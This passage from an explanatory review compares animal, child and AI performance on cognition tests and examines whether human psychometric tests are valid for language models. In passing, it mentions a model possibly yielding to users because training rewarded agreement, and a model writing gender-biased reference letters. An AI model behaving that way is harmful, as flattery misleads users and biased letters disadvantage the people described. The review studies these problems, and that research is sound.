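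5. Meet the subject where it is. Researchers should adapt a task so that the subject can take part, and make a note of any limitation they cannot remove.

The pigeons' switch from memorising to using a rule resembles Li and Webb's result with networks trained on ABA and ABB sequences. In both cases, the range of training examples affected which strategy the subject learned.

### Transitive inference

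Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on transitive inference. For example, if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, people can work out that Ann is taller than Cara without seeing Ann and Cara together. Researchers have reported similar behaviour in pigeons, rats, monkeys, crows and their relatives, and paper wasps.

Researchers can't tell a pigeon that A is "more than" B, so they use rewards to teach the order. In the simplest version, the animal learns to choose A over B and B over C, then sees A and C together for the first time. Most pigeons and rats choose A. But as Allen explains in *Transitive inference in animals*, they can do this without inference, because choosing A has always earned a reward and choosing C never has.

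The standard test therefore uses five items. The animal learns four pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E) and then has to choose between B and D.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its pairings in which choosing it earns a reward | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

B and D have the same reward record, so an animal that compared only those records would have no preference. Yet many species choose B. Some researchers took this as unambiguous evidence of inference, but others had already proposed an associative explanation called *value transfer*. B has appeared with A, which is always rewarded, and may have acquired some of A's value.

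Zentall and Sherburne tested value transfer with pigeons in 1994. The pigeons learned to choose A over B and C over D. Choosing A always earned a reward, choosing C earned one half the time, and choosing B or D never did. Nothing in this training ranked B above D, yet the pigeons tended to choose B over D. So value transfer does happen, and it could explain success on the five-item test.

A longer series makes this explanation harder to defend. With seven items, A to G, researchers can compare C with E. The neighbours of both have the same reward record, so direct value transfer gives neither an advantage. Defenders of association can reply that value passes from A to B and then to C, though Allen notes that each extra step makes this less plausible. Longer series also take a lot of training. Even jays, relatives of crows, needed hundreds of exposures to learn the six neighbouring pairs.

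Allen suspects that the materials partly explain such slow learning. In the original version for children, each colour stood for a rod of a particular length, so the colours had a natural order, but pigeons usually get arbitrary symbols. Domestic chickens seem to learn about rank much faster. A hen that sees a stranger defeat a bird that dominates her will not attack the stranger, even after just one fight.

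### Which errors separate the explanations?

People and animals usually find it easier to compare items that are further apart in the order, such as B and F rather than B and D. Psychologists call this the *symbolic distance effect*. It is what one would expect if a subject gives each item a rough position and compares the two positions. If the error in each position has a standard deviation of σ, the probability of a correct answer for items *d* places apart is

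P(correct) = Φ(*d* / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subject who instead reasons through the chain (B beats C, C beats D, and so on) has more chances to make a mistake when the items are further apart, so the effect should reverse.

A subject can also produce a distance effect with a simpler strategy, by learning only that A always wins and G always loses and guessing on pairs that include neither. Pairs whose items are far apart in the order are more likely to include A or G, so this subject will also do better on them. The table shows the expected accuracy of each strategy for a seven-item order, assuming that σ is 1.5 and that a step-by-step reasoner gets each step right 95% of the time and guesses after a mistake.

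| Places apart | Compares rough positions | Reasons step by step | Knows only the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 95% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 91% | 83% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 87% | 100% |

The ordinary distance effect is therefore evidence against step-by-step reasoning, but it cannot prove that an animal has a mental list. The rough positions could be places on an imagined line, as Drake University's *relational learning* page suggests for some animals, or just differences in how strongly the animal associates each item with reward. De Lillo and colleagues found the same effect in a simple artificial neural network that learned by correcting its errors.

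### GPT-4o takes the animal test

Rane and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the neighbouring pairs from a seven-item order and asked about every possible pair. The items were animals ranked by size, animals in the reverse of their true order, or random strings of characters. The wording used either "bigger than" or the symbol ">". The second experiment copied the procedure used with animals. The model chose between two neutral words and was told whether it was correct. After 60 trials, ten for each neighbouring pair, it chose between words it had never seen together. The accuracies reported for these experiments come from the draft of *Position* that the researchers submitted for review.

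| Task | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short problem, A against C or B against D | 100% |
| Animals in their true order | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order | 78% |
| Learning from "correct" and "incorrect" | 40% |

In the last task, GPT-4o learned each neighbouring pair within three to five trials but scored at chance on the new pairs. The researchers concluded that it lacks a general ability to make transitive inferences.

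The results show that GPT-4o's success depended on how the problem was presented. Its lower score on reversed animals suggests that real-world knowledge interfered. Its 92% on random strings is less impressive than it looks, because a subject that looked up the six given pairs, knew which items were at the two ends, and guessed on the rest would on average get 86% of the 21 possible pairs right. This strategy could also help explain the distance effect GPT-4o showed.

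The 40% is harder to interpret because there were only ten runs and GPT-4o had far less practice than most animals get. Feedback on pairs of words also doesn't imply that the words have an order. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each option beats one of the others, so the three can't be ranked. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point about their own version of the task in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. Training on neighbouring pairs doesn't determine the answers for the other pairs, so a subject's choices show what it tends to assume, not whether it is capable of the inference.

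### Learning in the weights and in the context

The comparison was also mismatched because an animal learns the pairs through lasting changes in its brain, while GPT-4o's weights were frozen and it had only a record of earlier trials in its context. Geerts and colleagues found that this difference matters by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to compare seven images of handwritten characters.

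Some of the networks were trained on the same order throughout and had to store it in their weights. They were trained only on neighbouring pairs but scored above chance on pairs at every distance, and they did better on pairs that were further apart, as animals do. Other networks got a new order in every training example, with the neighbouring pairs listed in the context. These networks were accurate on the listed pairs but made no transitive inferences. They had learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer, and they scored above chance on new pairs only when the pair included an item from one end of the order.

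The networks could do better with different training. When their training included pairs that were not neighbours, they learned to make transitive inferences from the context, but showed no distance effect. Practice on simple equations that relate one quantity to another also led to transitive inference, with a distance effect.

The closest equivalent of training a pigeon is to train the model's weights. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, trained four small language models to predict which of two sports teams or poker hands was likely to win, using only pairs that were next to each other in the order. The models generalised to the other pairs and, like people and animals, were less accurate on items in the middle of the order. These models are much smaller than GPT-4o, so the result cannot show how GPT-4o would have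 done. But it does show that failing to learn an order from feedback in the context is poor evidence about what a language model can learn through training.

Cheng and Lippl also added an exception. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and so on down to G, but E beats C. The models had to learn the exception without losing the rest of the order, so they should still have said that B beats F. Some did, but others did worse than chance on such comparisons, as the researchers had predicted from their mathematical theory. Testing the models only on a regular order would not have revealed this weakness.

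People can both remember an order and reason through a new one. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested for the two strategies using the direction of the distance effect, which is whether people do better or worse when two items are further apart in the order. Forty people learned one order of seven items through feedback, then answered questions about it from memory and about new items whose relations were shown on the screen. They were more accurate on familiar items when the two were further apart, but less accurate and slower on new items as the distance grew.

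Language models showed a similar reversal. The familiar questions were about facts, such as which country has more people, and the new ones were about the heights of people with arbitrary names. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the order on the familiar questions and fell with it on the new ones. Knowing the ends of the order makes distant pairs easier, so it cannot explain the fall.

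To test whether the models used two strategies, the researchers intervened on one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the part of its internal representation that encoded an item's familiar rank made the model worse at answering questions from memory but did not impair its reasoning about relations in the context. Disabling 32 of the components that read those relations had roughly the opposite effect. These results are much stronger evidence about how the model works than the error pattern alone, although they come from only one large model.

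Russin and colleagues know of no animal that has shown the reversed effect. Animals are at a disadvantage here because a person or a language model can read six new relations at once, whereas a pigeon has to learn them through many rewards, by which time they are no longer new. The lack of animal evidence might still mean that only people reason through a new order step by step.

### The Animal-AI Environment

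Besides single tasks such as transitive inference, researchers have tried to adapt a whole range of animal experiments for machines. The Animal-AI Environment is a video game that serves as a virtual laboratory. The player moves a small round animal around a fenced arena to collect green and yellow balls, which stand for food, while avoiding red ones. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes its main test set, the Animal-AI Testbed, which has 300 tasks with three versions each. The tasks range from finding food in an open space to remembering where it rolled while the lights were out, or choosing which block to push so that the food does not fall into a danger zone.

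More than 60 teams entered programs in a competition based on these tasks. They could train their programs in the environment but did not see the tests. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) then compared the entries with 59 children aged six to ten, who played 40 of the tasks. The children did significantly better overall than the best programs. The top two programs beat the children at finding food in the open and did about as well at choosing between rewards. The tasks on cause and effect, hidden objects and quantity were hard for both the programs and the children.

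Voudouris, Slater and colleagues later ran four more programs through all 900 tasks and worked out where they would have placed among 64 competitors.

| Program | How it worked | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | Learned from images over 25 million steps | 25th |
| Hand-written rules | Steered towards food and away from obstacles | 27th |
| Random actions | Chose actions at random | 60th |
| PPO | Learned from images over 25 million steps | 61st |

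Dreamer-v3 and PPO had an advantage over the competitors because they had trained on one of the three versions of every task, yet PPO still did no better than random. The hand-written program had a different advantage: it received the type and distance of each object directly, while the learning programs had to work these out from pictures 64 pixels wide. The hand-written program is a useful control because its 27th place shows that a program can do well on many of these tasks without any of the abilities the animal experiments were designed to test.

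*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the children's 40 tasks, with three attempts at each. The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and few of the others. They did worse than the children and never better than the ten best competition programs, but the three groups played under very different conditions.

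| | Children | Competition programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they saw | A continuous view | An image at every step | One image after each set of actions |
| How they moved | One action at a time | One action at a time | Short scripts such as "turn 90 degrees, go 10 steps" |
| Limit on actions | Time only | Time only | Time and 30 scripts |
| Preparation | A two-minute video, then practice from task to task | Up to millions of steps of training | Written instructions, with a fresh start on every task |

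A model that turned right round could miss food at its side, because it saw nothing until it had finished turning. Models often aimed slightly off, went past the food and had to come back. The researchers tried to make the preparation more equal by adding a worked example with pictures, like the children's video, but this made no notable difference on the three easiest levels.

Mecattaf and colleagues suggest that the models may lack children's physical common sense. But on the harder levels, a model could correctly infer where the food was and still fail to steer to it. The simple food-finding tasks partly control for this because they require steering but little reasoning, and the models failed some of those too. A better test would first train each model to steer reliably, as the researchers propose, or let it indicate where the food is instead of steering there.

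These models are now more than two years old, and newer results on the same tasks are hard to find. The most recent evidence comes from CheeseBench, a set of tasks based on rodent experiments that show the model the scene as text characters. Bugaud (2026) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, scored well below approximate values for rodents, while the leading commercial models largely closed the gap. However, one model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on the interface. Because the score reflects both the model and its interface, it would be misleading to call the model itself better or worse than a rat.

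### Raising chicks and networks on the same images

Even with a perfect interface, a language model and a child would bring very different experience to the test. Researchers cannot raise a child in an artificial visual world, but they can raise a chick in one. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can raise each one alone in a chamber and control everything it sees, a method called *controlled rearing*.

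The chicks hatch in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry them to the chambers. Screens on two walls then show a single virtual object, always from the same limited range of angles. The food is grain, because a heap of grain has no fixed shape and so does not behave like an object. Chicks imprint on the first thing they see, meaning they become attached to it and spend time near it. After a week, one screen shows the familiar object from a new angle and the other shows a different object. A camera records which screen the chick stays near.

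*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes an experiment with a control like the one in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The unfamiliar object is the same size and colour as the familiar one and appears from the angles the chick is used to. A chick that only preferred familiar-looking views would have little reason to choose the correct screen.

Chicks usually pass such tests after seeing only one object, while vision networks have typically trained on thousands or millions of labelled images. This comparison can exaggerate how much more data networks need, because a chick that walks around for a week sees its one object from a great many positions. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) describes networks trained on images of what a simulated animal would see as it moved around a virtual copy of the chamber.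 After training with only one object, these networks could also recognise it from new angles.

The 2023 study used a harder task, in which artificial agents had to move around the virtual chamber and develop their own preference for the object. The agents came to prefer it, much as chicks do. But nearly all the chicks recognised it from new angles, while the agents tended to recognise it only from angles like those they had seen. Together, the two studies suggest that networks are not limited by a lack of varied objects. The difficulty may come from learning from the images while also learning how to act, or from the agents' particular design.

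The comparison is still unequal. A network can train on the same recorded image many times, whereas a chick gets each glimpse once. In the 2021 experiment, the simulated animal's path determined which images the networks received, but real chicks choose where to go. Chicks also hatch with brains already shaped by evolution and by development inside the egg, and researchers can't match that starting point even when they match what the chicks see after hatching.

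Controlled rearing can show how much that starting point matters. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports two experiments with eight chicks each. The first group was raised without ever seeing one object pass behind another, but still succeeded at object permanence tasks. The second group saw objects disappear behind a screen and reappear somewhere else thousands of times, and never saw one stay where it had disappeared, but still behaved as if hidden objects stay put.

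A video model trained only on the second group's world would probably do the opposite, because its training rewards it for predicting what happens next. V-JEPA learned from videos that hidden objects persist. The groups of chicks were small, but their behaviour suggests that at least one species does not learn this by watching objects.

### What do animals add?

Researchers who compared models only with people could easily misread a success. An adult who works out that Ann is taller than Cara can usually explain the logic, but pigeons and wasps can pass some versions of the test without being able to give any such explanation. A model's correct answer therefore doesn't show that it used the same logic as the adult. Animal researchers have already identified several other ways to pass the test and designed experiments to distinguish them, and AI researchers can use this work straight away.

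Animals also help researchers separate an ability from language. A language model is trained on a great many human descriptions of objects, numbers and beliefs, and people cannot easily set language aside for an experiment. If a chick can track a hidden object, the ability does not depend on language, so a test of it should not require language either. Researchers can control a subject's whole visual history only with animals, so chicks are a better comparison than children for claims about how much data a learner needs.

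Animals are less useful than people for ranking machines. Rats run mazes for food, so their published scores depend on hunger and training as well as ability. A model may outperform rats at a text version of a maze but be unable to steer round a wall in the Animal-AI arena. For tasks that depend on reading, such as false-belief stories, people are still the only direct comparison.

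## Does a test designed for people or animals measure the same ability in a machine?

Even if a child and a language model take the same test under fair conditions, their scores may not mean the same thing. Psychologists can interpret scores on an established test because they have studied the people who take it, for instance by checking whether high scorers also do well on related tests. That evidence comes from one population and may not hold for another. The SAT helps American colleges compare applicants in their late teens, but it would be a poor way to compare six-year-olds, and a language model has even less in common with those applicants than a six-year-old does.

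Sühr and colleagues compare giving AI a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can state this objection exactly. They often model the score on a test item as

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero. The loading is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability, and the error covers everything else, including luck. A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if subjects with the same ability have the same distribution of scores in both. In this model, that requires both groups to have the same intercept, loading and distribution of errors. A weaker version requires only equal loadings. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large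 Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists check for invariance when they use a test on a new group of people, but researchers had been giving personality tests to language models without checking.

Rivière and colleagues found that one language model had partly learned to treat the word "thinks" as a sign that a character is mistaken. To see how this can cause problems, suppose that a child and a similar model take a false-belief test. Half the stories end with what the character "thinks", and half with where the character "looks". Belief-tracking ability is on a scale from 0 to 1.

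| | Intercept | Loading | Ability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, "thinks" stories | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Child, "looks" stories | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Model, "thinks" stories | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Model, "looks" stories | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Both average 70%. A researcher who applied the children's formula to the model would estimate its ability at (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75, but the true value is 0.5. If all the stories used "thinks", the model would score 90% and appear to have an ability of 1, and its score would stay the same even if it lost the ability altogether. The researcher could detect the problem by scoring the two kinds of story separately, or by including true-belief stories with "thinks", most of which this model would get wrong.

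Among Li and Webb's small networks, those that had learned the ABA rule scored about as well on ordinary items as those that had memorised tokens.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and should build tests for machines instead. They consider it an error to read a model's score as a measurement of a human trait without evidence that the test measures the same trait in models as in people (measurement invariance).

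Researchers tested for invariance by giving GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things, which should reflect open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60. In GPT-4's answers it was 0.25, and the loading on negative emotionality was almost as high, at 0.24. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers to the item and about 6% in GPT-4's.

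This comparison is limited because the 470 people differed in open-mindedness, whereas the 100 sets of answers came from one model, so most of their variation may have been random. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might produce equally weak loadings. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, which the researchers had to leave out. They report that invariance also failed when they created variation in other ways, such as having the model answer as different characters, but that result depends on which characters they chose.

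Their argument about average scores is stronger. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's average scores for the five main personality traits lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Questionnaires also include reversed items, on which agreeing lowers the score. Suppose half the items are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. It scores 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, so its average is 3, which is within the human range. A human-like average is therefore weak evidence of a human-like personality, because a model can get one by giving the same answer to every item.

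Sühr and colleagues also worry about how the public will interpret the scores. They argue that news of a model passing the bar exam encouraged trust in it, and they describe a case in which a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. They don't show that the lawyers relied on an exam score. But the bar exam was designed for people, who seldom invent court cases, so its designers had little reason to test for that.

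One reply is that a researcher can give a model a human task without assuming that its scores mean what they mean for people. *Machine Psychology* (2023) proposed using psychological methods to study language models' abilities and behaviour. To find out whether a model's answer changes when a character sees an object move, a researcher needs a good control story, not a scale calibrated on children. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people's and models' performance can be informative. Their objection is strongest when someone converts a model's score into a mental age, an IQ or a personality profile.

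A test for machines also has to be calibrated on machines, and researchers haven't settled what counts as one subject. Sohail and colleagues counted 2,099 separate runs of four language models as individual participants, while other researchers count each model as one individual. Even a large collection of models may contain few independent ones. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which developers had adapted from the same few originals. They list this as an open problem, along with how quickly models change.

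### Are tests built for machines any better?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles, Chollet warned that developers could work out the solutions to a human intelligence test and write them into a program. He recommended using psychologists' knowledge of test design to create new tests of broad abilities for machines. But building a test for machines does not guarantee that it measures what its designers want. For example, o3 sometimes solved ConceptARC puzzles with rules the designers had not intended.

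The largest review of the subject, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, most of them published between 2018 and 2024. A language model helped to screen the papers, and 29 experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
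|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence or an argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued their design was realistic. The reviewers also had to make difficult judgements, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it may not represent the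 tests leading developers rely on.

A test can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broader one. Bean and colleagues recommend steps such as defining the ability, isolating it from other skills, choosing representative items and analysing errors. Applying this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they judge it generally valid as a measure of how well models solve such problems, but want more clarity when someone treats the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

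Two proposals from 2026 would replace single scores with profiles of several abilities. *Just aware enough* focuses on awareness, which it defines as the abilities to process, store and use information in pursuit of a goal, whether or not the system is conscious. The evaluation should suit the system's own domain, work for a single machine or a swarm, and predict how the system will perform. Researchers could then compare a swarm of firefighting drones with a network that reads medical images, even though no single task would suit both.

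*Machine Psychometrics* proposes a profile called a Machine Mindprint, whose dimensions include calibration, resistance to suggestion and stability across contexts. Calibration is promising because its definition does not depend on people. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Resistance to suggestion is harder to define for a machine. A model might give in to a user because it has changed its estimate of the facts or because its training rewarded agreement, and a test would have to distinguish these causes. The proposal still needs evidence that its profile predicts how systems behave in use.

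### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Sühr and colleagues mainly warn against crediting machines with human traits. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against the opposite mistake. They argue that AI researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without having the ability, but seldom consider that it might fail despite having it.

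One form of this bias, *auxiliary oversight*, is the assumption that a failure always shows that the ability is missing. Extra task demands can cause such failures, and so can too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researcher chooses before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for some glow sticks because the "____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", but after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the early mistake did not show that it was unable to solve the problem.

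Interference between two processes can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on small networks trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Midway through training, one network had already developed a general method for these sums, but a test would have missed it because memorised answers interfered and caused mistakes on new sums. The network's performance improved later as the memorised answers disappeared.

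The other form of the bias that Millière and Rathkopf describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, which means denying that a model has an ability just because it works differently from a person. They give the example of a model that has learned a general method of addition that people don't use. That model can add, but one that only looks up memorised sums can't, because it can't handle new sums. On this view, a model's ability should be judged by how widely its method works rather than by whether the method resembles a human one.

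Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a model does not have to match them in every respect. They are replying to the objection that human thought is the natural standard because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Their reply works well for addition, because anything that reliably gets new sums right can add. It works less well for theory of mind, which is defined partly by how the answer is produced, since the definition mentions attributing beliefs to others. An evaluator can accept any reliable method only if the goal is to match people's answers rather than the computation that produces them.

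The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a related mistake, *anthropofabulation*, in which animals or machines are judged against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a neural network while dismissing people's grammatical mistakes as slips. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark and the altered false-belief stories raised a similar problem, because infants and adults often did not give the expected responses either. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to test people on exactly the same items.

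### Can both charges be right about the same result?

The same test result can prompt both anthropomorphic and anthropocentric bias, if the biases concern different conclusions. Suppose that a network gets every new sum right by a method no person uses. An observer who concludes that it adds as people do shows anthropomorphic bias, while one who concludes that it cannot really add shows anthropocentric bias. The correct answers refute neither conclusion. A researcher would have to study the network's method to correct the first observer and test the network on a wide range of sums to correct the second.

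The same total score can overstate a model's ability on some puzzles and understate it on others. For example, a model might solve 70 of 100 puzzles, 15 of them by a shortcut. On 15 of the 30 it fails, it might work out the right rule but make a mistake in drawing the answer. The model has then understood 70 puzzles, which matches its score, but those 70 include 15 that it failed. The score would be a misleading guide to how the model will do when the shortcut stops working or when it no longer has to draw. On ConceptARC, o3 both used shortcuts and failed to draw answers it had worked out.

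The charges of bias conflict when they concern the same failure and the same ability. When GPT models failed letter-string problems in a scrambled alphabet, either they could not reason by analogy, or they could but failed because the problems also required counting. Accusing the other side of bias cannot settle which explanation is right. Researchers need further evidence, which they usually look for in other tests, in behaviour outside the test, or inside the model.

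### Do different tests of one ability agree?

If two tests measure the same ability, subjects who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call this *convergent validity*. Scores on a test should also correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of validity in 56 benchmarks, using answers from 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Rankings from safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly. Rankings from capability benchmarks did agree, but often no more closely within a group than between groups, so a test of "reasoning" and a test of "knowledge" may not measure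 different things. In some cases, a shared format predicted agreement better than a shared aim did.

BBQ, a set of questions designed to measure social bias, seemed to be misclassified, because models' accuracy on it agreed more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

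For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also hid 20% of the individual answers and tried to predict them, once by assuming that each model had a single ability governing both benchmarks and once by assuming a separate ability for each. If assuming separate abilities gives better predictions, the benchmarks probably measure different things. But a poor match between two benchmarks does not prove that either is invalid, since two good tests may define "safety" differently.

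Two unrelated tests will also agree if the models being compared differ a lot in size, because larger models do better on most tests. If each test correlates with size at 0.9 and the two have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that when researchers analyze benchmark scores with the usual statistical methods for finding human abilities, the main "ability" they find is often a stand-in for size.

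Kearns addresses this by modeling size and ability separately. Size influences a model's abilities, which, along with measurement error, determine its scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor that had stood in for size. It also predicted scores on tests it had not used more accurately than methods based mainly on size. Nobody seems to have applied it to false-belief or number tests, where it could show whether two tests still agree after accounting for size.

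*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) would go further and require a *nomological network*, a theory of which abilities should go together and which should not. In its example, a theory of human intelligence holds that reasoning and working memory are related, but some studies suggest that language models are very good at reasoning and have poor working memory. This mismatch with the theory could mean that one of the tests is invalid or that the two abilities are less closely connected in a machine, and the theory cannot show which explanation is right.

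### Do scores predict behaviour outside the test?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They then gave the models everyday tasks in which the same attitudes might appear. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised people with moral dilemmas.

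The models' scores on different questionnaires were correlated in the same directions as people's. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Models that scored higher on respect for authority also tended to score higher on a patronising form of sexism (0.43), and those that scored higher on concern for fairness tended to score lower on hostility towards women (−0.37). With only 17 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

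The scores still failed to predict how the models behaved in the everyday tasks, with correlations that were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can count against them in hiring. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed many answers, and one model kept only 19% of its answers to the sexism questionnaire.

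The everyday tasks are also imperfect measures, and each questionnaire had only one, so a different task might have given a different result. But the study shows why agreement between tests is not enough to establish what they measure. All three tests were questionnaires, and they may have agreed because they measured how each model responds to questionnaires.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a gap between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. This is strong evidence against questionnaires, which rely on self-description, but weaker evidence against the methods of infant and animal research, which do not.

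Behavioural tests need the same check, and the results so far vary by model, so a test validated on one model may not be valid for another. In Slater and colleagues' study of planting beliefs, questions about a finished story were a fair guide to how well GPT-5 could act but a poor guide to how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 could.

### What can researchers learn from inside the model?

Evidence about a model's internal processing can show how it reached an answer. Anthropomorphic and anthropocentric conclusions are most often wrong about this. Millière and Rathkopf consider such evidence the most direct way to find out whether an irrelevant factor caused a failure. A psychologist who suspects that nerves spoiled a child's performance can only retest the child in a calmer setting, but a researcher with an open model can disable the component that may be interfering and rerun the same item.

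A probe can find information that the model does not use, so changing the information and observing the effect gives much better evidence of use. Li and Webb did this by swapping the roles inside their ABA networks, and found a difference that the ordinary test scores had not shown.

This method has mostly worked on small networks and simple tasks, and outside researchers can't use it on a commercial model whose weights are private. It also requires researchers to know what to look for. For ABA patterns, they could say in advance what a general rule would look like inside a network. But psychologists still disagree about how people work out what others believe. A researcher who found the mechanism behind a model's false-belief answers could test how widely it works, but couldn't yet tell whether people use the same one.
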